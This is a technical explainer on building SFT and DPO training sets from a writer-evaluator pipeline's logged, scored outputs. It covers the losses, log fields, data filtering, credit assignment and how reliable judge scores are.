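# Fine-tuning a language model on its own pipeline's scored outputs

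## How a pipeline comes to score its own work

Fine-tuning a language model on its own pipeline's scored outputs means training it further on texts it wrote earlier, using a model's scores to determine which texts count as good. A pipeline here is a fixed sequence of model calls that turns a request into a finished output. One call, the writer, produces a draft. Another, the evaluator, checks the draft against written criteria and returns a verdict, often a score from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the writer revises the draft using the evaluator's comments, and the evaluator scores the revision. The loop ends when a text passes or the run reaches its limit of attempts. The same model can fill both roles under different prompts.

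Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a code example, implements the loop in a page of Python. The evaluator answers PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL and adds feedback; the next prompt to the writer contains that feedback and all earlier attempts. The function returns the accepted text and all earlier attempts, but prints the verdicts without storing them. By 2026 the same loop was a commercial product. Its manual, Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, describes how a developer supplies a list of criteria (a rubric) and a grader with its own context window checks the work against them, for three cycles by default and twenty at most. Each check is logged with a result, an explanation and the revision number. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes one customer, Spiral, a writing service that scores every draft against editorial principles and the user's voice and returns only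 the drafts that pass.

Drafts that fall short do not reach the user, but a log can keep them, which is why such logs look like free training data. A run that needed one revision holds a request, two texts written for it, and a verdict on each. Comparable material is expensive to buy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more and one model judgement at under a cent, and the pipeline's operator has already paid for the model judgements. If the final texts are better than the first drafts, a model trained on them might also write at the first attempt what now takes several calls. Anthropic reports that its grading loop raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in internal tests.

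### The two losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target texts for given prompts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. SFT raises the probability of the token that the target text has there. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, appears in Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, in its standard form:

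$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target text of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights, $\pi_\theta$ the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the preceding tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training set $\mathcal{D}$. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one at 0.1 adds 2.3, so training acts mostly on tokens to which the model gives low probability. Practitioners normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains, because the model should learn to answer requests, not predict them.

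The evaluator score is used only beforehand, when someone picks a threshold and keeps the texts that score above it. The formula itself doesn't include the score, so a text that scored a perfect 10 counts as much in training as one that barely passed. The failed drafts aren't used in training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the failures too. Its unit is the preference pair: one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which at the time took two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a separate model that outputs a quality score, on human comparisons. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write texts that earn a high reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the starting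 model. For a given prompt, left out of the notation from here on, the best possible solution to that second stage has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log\pi^*(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\bigr)$. The constant is very costly to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the constant cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no reward model to train:

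$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model at the start of DPO, so $\Delta(y)$ measures how much training has changed the log-probability of the text $y$ since then.

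Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer is a little over a third as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when both changes were zero. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same changes give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. A larger $\beta$ therefore means that a smaller change is enough to lower the loss, and the model stays closer to its reference.

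The loss doesn't require the chosen answer to become more probable. If its log-probability fell by 1 while the rejected answer's fell by 4, the margin would again be 0.3. According to Lambert, both probabilities often drop in practice, the rejected answer's further, and it is unclear which texts gain the probability the pair loses.

For anyone with evaluator scores, DPO's more important omission is the size of the score gap. DPO uses only which answer won, so it treats a pair scored 9 and 3 the same as a pair scored 7 and 6. Its updates do vary in strength across pairs and over the course of training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, carries a weight that grows when the model being trained ranks the two answers the wrong way round. In the example above, that weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43. But the weight depends on the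 model's own probabilities, not on the evaluator's scores. Later variants restore some of the missing information. REBEL adds the difference in reward-model scores to the loss, and ODPO requires the two likelihoods to differ by at least a set offset. In plain DPO, the gap can matter only earlier, when someone decides which pairs to include.

### Origins

The practice of training a language model on its own filtered reasoning began with an answer key, rather than an evaluator, as the filter. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that ended in the known right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle using the improved model to write the next round. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice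 test, the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. Questions that the model never solved produced no examples, so the researchers revealed the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. A log of scored drafts likewise provides no examples for tasks where no draft passed, and most writing tasks have no answer key that could be used to produce them.

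Later that year, a model's judgements replaced some human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on its own revised answers, then had a model pick the better of two answers using a short written principle. They needed only about ten such principles. They used the picks to train a reward model for harmlessness, but still relied on human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

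*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used the loop without any training. A single model drafted, criticised the draft and rewrote it, for up to four cycles. Across seven tasks, the average gain over a single pass was about 20 percentage points, but gains varied widely. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses in preference tests rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on mathematical word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's did not change. The mathematics gains were small because the evaluation step failed. In 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5%. The models could therefore revise well enough, but in mathematics they could not detect when an answer needed revising. For the same reason, scores from such an evaluator would make poor training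 labels, whatever loss function was used.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) then trained a model on scores it gave itself. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them from 0 to 5, and learned by DPO to prefer the highest-scored answer to the lowest.

### Offline data in 2026

SFT and DPO on a fixed file are offline methods, since all the texts exist before training starts. On-policy training instead uses texts produced by the current version of the model being trained. Logged texts from that model are on-policy at the first update but become more outdated with every later one. Texts from a different model, such as a large commercial model whose outputs are used to train a small open one, are never on-policy. Opinions differ on how much this matters for DPO. Lambert recounts that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, found that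 some of the answers had to come from the model being trained, while the teams behind two open models from 2025 took chosen answers from one large outside model and rejected answers from a very small one, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than which model produced them.

Leading developers now put much of their effort into methods that generate fresh text during training. In reinforcement learning on evaluator scores, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them against a rubric made for that prompt, and the update makes the better answers more likely. Lambert describes this as an established way to improve skills that have no simple answer key, such as scientific reasoning and factuality. On-policy self-distillation provides more detailed feedback on each text. Cui and colleagues describe one model acting as both a student,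 which gets only the request, and a teacher, which also gets privileged information such as a correct solution. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position, whereas reinforcement learning usually provides a single score for the whole answer. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, used a version of this method for its Composer 2.5 coding model, with a judge that inserted a hint where it found a common bug.

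Reinforcement learning and self-distillation can't run on an archive of texts and scores alone, because both need the current model to write new answers during training. Reinforcement learning also needs an evaluator to score those answers, and self-distillation needs privileged information good enough to teach from. SFT and DPO need only the archive, the model's weights and a training script, which is a good reason for someone with only logs to start with them. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style training on model-generated preference data. The loss in quality appears to be modest. DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, and Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice of algorithm.

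However, logs contain few answers per prompt, even by offline standards. SFT on a model's own best-scored outputs is a long-established technique called rejection sampling, and successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt before keeping the best. A pipeline that stops after three cycles logs a handful at most, and only one if the first draft passes.

### Where the label comes from

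Both losses work the same way no matter who or what judged a text to be good, or better than another, but the source of those judgments strongly affects what the model can learn from the data.

When the same model writes and scores the text, the scores add no outside knowledge, so training can help only if the model recognises good text more reliably than it produces it. Cui and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis, that evaluation is easier than generation, as the core of self-distillation. In self-distillation, however, the teacher is given the correct answer, while the evaluator in a self-scoring pipeline usually gets only the criteria.

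A stronger model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, brings in judgement that the writer lacks. In most popular preference datasets, a leading model rates the outputs of other models. Training on such labels transfers some of the judge's skill to the writer, along with some of its faults, so the gains are weak evidence of what the writer could have achieved on its own scores. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. For example, a judge's bias toward long answers affects the whole dataset, whereas a human annotator's mistakes tend to be scattered.

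An outside check, such as a unit test or the answer key in *STaR*, does not depend on a model's opinion, but it can miss flaws it was not designed to detect. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a filter on final answers lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

A grader with a separate context window does not see the writer's reasoning, but it may well be the same model. In a 2026 account of its work on long-running coding agents, Anthropic found that separating the writer from the grader did not by itself remove the grader's leniency towards model-written work. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to the grader's prompt. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a grader for research briefs that opens every cited web address and checks every quotation. This grader can look up whether a quotation appears on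 the cited page, but its judgment of whether the brief covers its subject well enough is still a model's opinion. The log records both results as a single "satisfied".

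## Turning logged runs into training records

An evaluator's verdict of "satisfied" is enough to end a run, but a training set needs the exact text the model read, the text it wrote, the score, and a record of which evaluator gave the score and by which criteria. Operators can rarely reconstruct these details later, so building a dataset starts with choosing a log format that saves them.

### What each run must store

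Every model call needs its own record. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for logging calls to language models, covers most of what that record should contain, including the input and output messages, the reason generation stopped, and an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, because a request for "gpt-4" can return an answer from "gpt-4-0613". This matters for training because if a provider replaces the model behind the evaluator in June, a score of 7 from May may not mean the same as a 7 from July. The list has a field for a prompt's name, but a developer has to add fields for the prompt's version and for linking a revision to its draft.

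Here is one invented run, in which the writer revised its draft once:

| Field | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | c-101 | c-102 |
| Revises | – | c-101 |
| Writer model | writer-2026-09 | writer-2026-09 |
| Writer prompt version | write-v3 | revise-v2 |
| Exact input | instructions, request | instructions, request, draft, comments |
| Stop reason | finished | finished |
| Evaluator model | judge-2026-08 | judge-2026-08 |
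| Evaluator prompt version | grade-v5 | grade-v5 |
| Score | 5 | 8 |
| Comments | "Omits the hours and the offer of help." | "Complete and clear." |

A training record can easily contain the wrong input. *Roller* (2026), a tool for collecting records of agent runs, comes from the Valen Team, a group at three Chinese universities. It distinguishes the requests sent to the model from the session log kept by the surrounding software. When a conversation grows too long, that software may replace the early history with a summary before the next call, while the session log still contains the full history. Replaying that log as one long example would train the model to answer after a history it never received. Roller therefore captures the requests themselves and starts a new training record whenever a request doesn't simply extend the previous one. If it lacks the evidence to do this, it exports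 no record. A write-and-revise pipeline has the same problem on a smaller scale if its code trims long drafts or inserts a user's preferences just before a call.

A run can have the wrong settings and still pass. In a test of 196 combinations of agent software, model and reasoning level, Roller found eight in which the reasoning level clearly conflicted with the one requested. In one of them, the run was set to low effort, but every outgoing request specified high. The task still passed, so a filter on scores alone would have kept the run.

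### From the log to the rows

Hugging Face, the company behind the open-source training library TRL, documents the two row formats in its manuals. A row for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* can consist of just a prompt and a completion, while Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* takes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The invented run provides one of each:

```json
{"prompt": "Write a notice to tenants: lift repair on 14 May, 9:00 to 13:00. Offer help to anyone who can't use the stairs (phone 555-0142).",
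 "completion": "The lift will be out of service on 14 May from 9:00 to 13:00. If you can't use the stairs, call 555-0142 and we will help."}

{"prompt": "Write a notice to tenants: lift repair on 14 May, 9:00 to 13:00. Offer help to anyone who can't use the stairs (phone 555-0142).",
 "chosen": "The lift will be out of service on 14 May from 9:00 to 13:00. If you can't use the stairs, call 555-0142 and we will help.",
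 "rejected": "Dear tenants, please note that lift maintenance will take place on 14 May. We apologise for any inconvenience."}
```

Both rows pair the revision with the original request, although the writer produced it from a longer prompt that also contained the draft and the comments. Neither row includes the scores, which belong in a separate index with the call IDs and version numbers. That way, someone can rebuild the file under a different threshold without rereading the raw log.

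For rows in this format, TRL leaves the prompt out of the SFT loss by default. It labels each completion token with the token itself and each prompt token with −100, which the loss function skips. If the request takes 50 tokens and the notice 40, the model processes all 90, but only the notice's 40 contribute to the loss.

A row with a single text field has no boundary between prompt and completion, so the model also learns to write requests. A conversational row needs an extra setting to restrict the loss to the assistant's messages. The trainer also cuts sequences at a maximum length, which can train the model on long reports that are missing their endings.

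In DPO, too, only the answers' tokens count towards the loss.

A pipeline that calls tools needs finer control. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe AgentTune, a Python library that gives each part of a run its own weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the request and $w_i$ is the weight of token $i$. The weight is 1 for the model's prose and reasoning, 2 for a tool call, and 0 for text returned by a tool. Tool calls count double because a malformed call does more damage than an imprecise sentence. AgentTune's accompanying mask uses "true" for tokens the loss should exclude, while TRL's completion mask uses "true" for tokens it should include. A developer who passes AgentTune's mask to TRL without inverting it would train the model on the tool results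 instead of its own writing.

### Malformed scores and duplicates

The evaluator returns text such as "8/10", and a script has to extract the number. If a reply has no number, or has 85 on a ten-point scale, the script should log it as unscored, never as zero. Suppose a draft scored 7 and the evaluator timed out on the revision. Recording the timeout as 0 creates a pair with a seven-point gap and marks the draft as the better text, even though the evaluator never scored the revision.

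Roller records a valid zero as a score, and a crash, timeout or missing score as an error. Its headline benchmark averages still count unscored runs as zero, which is reasonable when comparing models, since a model should not gain from failing to finish. This can lower an average substantially. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.5 on one agent benchmark with 245 valid runs out of 300, but about 57 over the valid runs alone. A training label should never mix the quality of a text with the reliability of the software in this way.

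Scores from different versions of the evaluator prompt also need to be kept separate. If version 5 graded the draft and version 6 graded the revision, part of the score difference may come from the prompt change. The safest course is to drop the pair or rescore both texts with one version.

Logs contain duplicates because software sometimes records one reply twice and because users repeat requests. Roller removes a second recording only if the text, source and token usage all match within the same turn, so it keeps replies that the model really did repeat. Each identical row adds to the loss, so a standard apology that appears twenty times has twenty times the weight of a text that appears once. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies, such as the same notice with a different date, require a cap on the number of rows from any one kind of request.

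Some records look complete but aren't. Roller's export rules reject runs that failed or timed out, final responses that hit the token limit, and empty final answers. The token-limit rule matters most for a writing pipeline, because an evaluator may well give an 8 to a text that is missing its last paragraph.

### A worked example with 10,000 runs

A hypothetical log contains 10,000 runs, with duplicates and malformed scores already removed. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the threshold is 8. The pipeline accepts 4,000 first drafts and revises the other 6,000 once. Of those revisions, 3,900 score 8 or higher.

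| Outcome | Runs | SFT rows | Draft–revision pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft accepted | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Revision accepted | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Revision still below 8 | 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,900 | 6,000 |

The 6,000 pairs are only candidates for the DPO file. The revision scored at least two points higher than the draft in 3,300 of them, one point higher or the same in 2,100, and lower in 600. If the builder requires a gain of at least two points, the file has 3,300 rows. A pair with equal scores has no winner. Where the revision scored lower, the draft could serve as the chosen answer.

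The two files overlap, but neither contains the other. A revision that rose from 3 to 6 gives a preference pair but no SFT row. One that rose from 7 to 8 gives an SFT row but no pair, because it falls short of the two-point rule. At least 600 revisions must have given an SFT row and no pair, since 3,900 passed and only 3,300 gained two points or more.

The two files also draw on different requests, because the pipeline revises only drafts that fail. In the example, the 40% of requests that passed at the first attempt provide just over half of the SFT rows and none of the pairs. The SFT file has no rows from the 21% of requests where even the revision failed, which are the ones where the writer most needs to improve. SFT on this log therefore leans towards easy requests, which the writer can already handle, while DPO trains it only on hard ones, with no pairs to show whether the behaviour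 it learns also suits easy requests. "Easy" and "hard" here mean only that one evaluator gave one draft a high or low score.

One remedy is to break the rule for a small random share of requests. If the pipeline wrote a second draft for one accepted request in twenty, the example would gain 200 comparisons on easy requests and need only 200 more writer calls and 200 more scores. Runs that never finish are harder to recover. In two of Roller's collection runs, of 718 attempts, 700 produced a usable trace and 642 saved a finished file. The missing ones were probably not a random sample.

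### One score for several model calls

So far each score has covered a single text from a single call, but many pipelines make several calls to produce one output. A research brief may need one call to write search queries, another to plan an outline and a third to write the text, with a score only for the finished brief. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each call contributed to that score.

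The simplest method is to give every call in a run the run's final score. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) automates this with a procedure called BootstrapFinetune. DSPy is a framework for building pipelines out of modules, each with one task and its own prompt. BootstrapFinetune runs the pipeline on a set of training inputs and records each module's inputs and outputs as a trace. It keeps the whole trace only if the final output passes a metric. It then splits each remaining trace into one prompt-and-completion example per module and fine-tunes on these examples.

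In the first experiment, T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, learned from traces generated by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It answered 39.3% of development questions correctly on HotPotQA, where each question requires facts from two Wikipedia pages. Because the traces came from a larger model, the result doesn't show what a model can learn from its own traces.

A year later, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) tested that in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, using the same model to write the traces and learn from them. They pooled the examples from all modules into one file and trained a single set of weights for every role. They also deliberately replaced the prompt in each example with a plain one, so the training input could differ from the logged input. They used an answer key as the filter, as in *STaR*. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over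 three runs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the Iris task is to identify a flower's species from its measurements.

| Model and task | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | Prompt optimisation only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotPotQA | 17.2 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 37.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 40.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Iris | 26.0 | 29.3 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
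| Llama 2 7B, HotPotQA | 13.2 | 12.2 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, Iris | 0.0 | – | 56.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotPotQA | 31.6 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 72.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Iris | 48.0 | 37.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

Fine-tuning alone helped little and made results worse on two tasks. Prompt optimisation alone did better in every case. It tries many selections of a few successful traces as worked examples in the prompt and keeps the selection that does best on held-out questions, whereas fine-tuning trains on every trace that passes. A shortage of data probably explains part of the difference. Llama 2 got so few flowers right that there was nothing to train on, which is why its entry is a dash. Llama 3 had 50 training flowers and was right about half the time, so perhaps two dozen examples were left to train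 on. Only HotPotQA used a pipeline with several modules, so it is the only real test of giving all modules the same credit. Fine-tuning changed scores there by +5.7, −1.0 and +3.2 points. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, but it still seems sound to try a log's best runs as prompt examples before fine-tuning on it.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that filtering methods like this select which runs to learn from but don't assign credit to the individual steps within a run. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) reports that DSPy sometimes kept a trace whose final response was correct even though an earlier module had produced a wrong output, which then became a model example for that module. For example, a search query can find nothing useful and the writer module can still answer correctly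 from memory, so the failed query enters the training set as a good one. The paper adds explicit checks to the intermediate steps, such as requiring a query to have fewer than 100 characters and to differ from previous queries, and has the module try again when a check fails.

In mathematics, *FAPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions that reached the right answer, across several models. According to *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a model trained on its own solutions of this kind learns answers more than methods. Still, discarding every flawed solution may be a mistake, because in FAPO's experiments they helped the model improve quickly early in training, though they held it back later. An evaluator that reads only a finished text is less reliable than an answer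 key, because it can miss errors in the final output as well as in the steps.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) judge each call separately in *FlowCompile*. They run a pipeline with GPT-5 in every role on problems with known answers, and log each call. A judge model then receives the problem, the correct answer, the full trace, and the prompt and output of one call. It decides whether that call was well executed and helped to produce the result, and only calls that pass remain in the dataset for that role. They use these datasets to measure how well cheaper models perform each role and do no fine-tuning, though the same filter could select SFT rows. Two features limit the filter's use on a writing log. The judge sees the correct answer, which a writing task can't supply. Its prompt also describes the pipeline's overall answer as high quality, which may well make it lenient towards the individual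 steps.

Rerunning the later steps gives more direct evidence. *Optimas* (2025), a method for tuning pipelines, runs two candidate outputs of one component through the rest of the pipeline several times each and prefers the one with the higher average final score. Suppose four drafts from outline A score 8, 9, 7 and 8, while four from outline B score 5, 7, 6 and 6. The averages are 8 and 6, so A and B form a preference pair for the planning step, with A preferred, though no evaluator read either outline. *MALT* (2024) applies the same idea to a pipeline much like the writing loop, with a generator, a verifier that criticises and a refiner. It samples several critiques for each answer and several refinements for each critique, then uses the final results to label the outputs of each step, which gives SFT and DPO data for each role. A critique's label depends on the quality of the refinements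 that follow it. The method requires new runs, because an operational log usually holds only one outline and one set of comments per draft.

### Score, completion and eligibility

A high score does not show that a run finished properly, and neither fact settles whether the record belongs in a training set, so Roller stores the three separately. In Roller's fine-tuning experiment, the Valen Team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on runs by another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and varied how much of the teacher's reasoning they kept in the training data. On 20 held-out slide-making tasks, the untrained model scored 9.40 out of 10. Removing only stretches of reasoning above 2,000 characters raised the score to 9.62, and all 20 runs reported completion. Removing all reasoning gave the highest score, 9.70, but only seven runs reported completion, although all 20 had saved their slides. Choosing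 by score alone would have selected the model that usually failed to end its runs properly. Differences of a few tenths on 20 tasks are weak evidence about slide quality, and they are not evidence about self-training because the teacher was a different model. The drop from 20 completions to seven is much harder to attribute to chance.

AgentTune makes a similar separation within the log. It records each reward as a separate event, labelled as applying to a step, a turn or the whole run, and leaves rewards out when it exports SFT rows. The lighter of its two grades of log records enough for evaluation or audit, but trying to export SFT rows from it raises an error because it lacks the token positions needed to set the loss. Lyngkhoi and colleagues acknowledge that their format loses some information. When an agent retries a task, the log keeps only the accepted path, so the failed attempts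 that DPO needs as rejected answers are gone. The log also has no field for the model that wrote an event, so assigning credit between a writer and an evaluator requires reconstructing which model wrote what. A pipeline's own log should keep failed attempts and record which model wrote each event.

Regardless of its score, a record is legally ineligible if the user has not given whatever permission this use requires, or if it contains personal data that the operator may not use for training. OpenTelemetry warns that both input and output messages are likely to contain personal data. In the tenant notice example, the phone number appears in both the request and the accepted text. One of Roller's export formats replaces user names, account identifiers and credentials, and lists doubtful matches for a person to review. Provider terms may also restrict training on a model's outputs, and they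 change. The operator should read the current terms for both the writer and the evaluator, since the evaluator's scores and comments are model outputs too.

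## How reliable a single score is

Even when a record has the right input, a finished text and a valid score, the score can be off by a point or more. Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so an evaluator may give the same text two different scores if run twice, and the log holds the score from only one run.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score 58 answers 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. If one answer gets a single score of 8 and another gets a single score of 9, that is weak evidence that the second is better. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) collected ten scores per answer from each of twelve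 open models. The most consistent models gave their own most common score for an answer 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero removes much of the variation. When Yagubyan's models chose the better of two answers, a temperature of zero cut the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But at temperature zero the evaluator returns its most probable score nearly every time, even if that score is wrong.

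### Quality plus noise

The simplest model of the problem comes from psychological testing. It treats a score $s$ as the text's quality $q$ plus random noise $e$, and defines reliability $\rho$ as the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

$$s = q + e, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects real differences and 30% is measurement error, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains. If $\mu$ is the average score, the best linear estimate of a text's quality is

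$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \rho\,(s - \mu)$$

If the mean is 7 and quality and noise have equal variances, then $\rho = 0.5$, and a score of 9 implies an expected quality of $7 + 0.5 \times 2 = 8$. This pull towards the average is regression to the mean.

Suppose a log has 90 texts of quality 7 and 30 of quality 9, and the evaluator scores a third of each group two points too high, a third correctly and a third two points too low. Then 30 of the weaker texts receive a 9 because they were scored too high, and 10 of the better texts receive a 9 because they were scored correctly. The average quality of those 40 texts is 7.5. Keeping the top scores always favours texts that were scored too high, so the average score of a selected training set overstates its quality.

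Averaging $k$ independent ratings divides the noise variance by $k$. With three ratings, reliability in the first example rises to $1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75$, and an average score of 9 implies an expected quality of 8.5. With ten ratings, the same average would imply an expected quality of only about 8.8, so the first few extra ratings bring most of the benefit.

Yagubyan's two models had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77. Those figures are probably low for a typical log, because the answers were all good, with average scores above 9, and so varied little in quality. Reliability depends on the set of texts as well as on the evaluator. With Yagubyan's noise variance of 0.36, an evaluator's reliability would be 0.74 on a log where the variance in quality is 1, but 0.36 on drafts for a single request, where that variance might be only 0.2.

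Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar difference in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in its scores was between prompts, so a high score may reflect the prompt as much as the answer. Picking the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the gain over a random pick that perfect selection would have. On a smaller sample, that figure varied by evaluator, from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. It was 2% in a pilot that used several answers from the same model, which is closest to a pipeline's situation, but the pilot covered only 24 prompts.

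### What averaging can't remove

Some errors, such as a bias towards long answers, recur every time the evaluator scores the same text. Adding a bias term $b$ to the model gives $s = q + b + e$, so the average of many ratings approaches $q + b$ instead of $q$.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of the error in a model's scores remains after repeated readings. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Among essays on the same topic, differences that the models agreed on had a variance of 13,716. Each model's consistent reaction to particular essays added 3,471, and variation between repeated readings added 1,877. With one reading by one model, the agreed part therefore makes up 72% of the variance. Three readings raise it to 77%, but more readings by the same model can't raise it above 80%. One reading by each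 of two models would raise it to 84%. An operator who wants a second rating should therefore consider using a different model.

Even the part of a score that evaluators agree on isn't the same as quality, since they can share a bias, including a preference for text like their own. The twelve models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, partly because the human scores contain errors too. Sunkavalli advises using repeated calls for stability and a sample of human-scored texts for accuracy.

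The models also differed in severity, with the strictest and most lenient averaging 219 points apart on the same essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. A constant offset preserves a model's ranking of the texts but changes how many pass a fixed threshold.

Each repeated rating also has to be newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of 350,000 judgements, the service that relayed the calls at first answered 99.8% of the repeats with a stored copy of an earlier reply. These copies would have made the evaluator look perfectly consistent, but Anand noticed them because the log included response identifiers.

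### Bunching and ties

Evaluators tend to use only a few values near the top of the scale, whereas the noise model assumes that scores can fall anywhere. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, some strong models' scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for answers the dataset marked as the worse of two. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and one large Qwen model put most of its scores close to 10. This bunching makes small errors more damaging, because if nearly all scores are 7 or 8, a one-point error can move a text from the bottom of the distribution to the top.

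Single scores also produce ties, which can't supply a preference pair. Giving the evaluator more numbers to choose from helps only partly. Landesberg's GPT-5 evaluator could use any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used about 20 of them and tied 67% of the pairs. When Girrbach and colleagues moved Llama 3 70B from a five-point to a ten-point scale, ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs. Judged against GPT-4's preferences, correctly ordered pairs rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrongly ordered pairs by 4.3.

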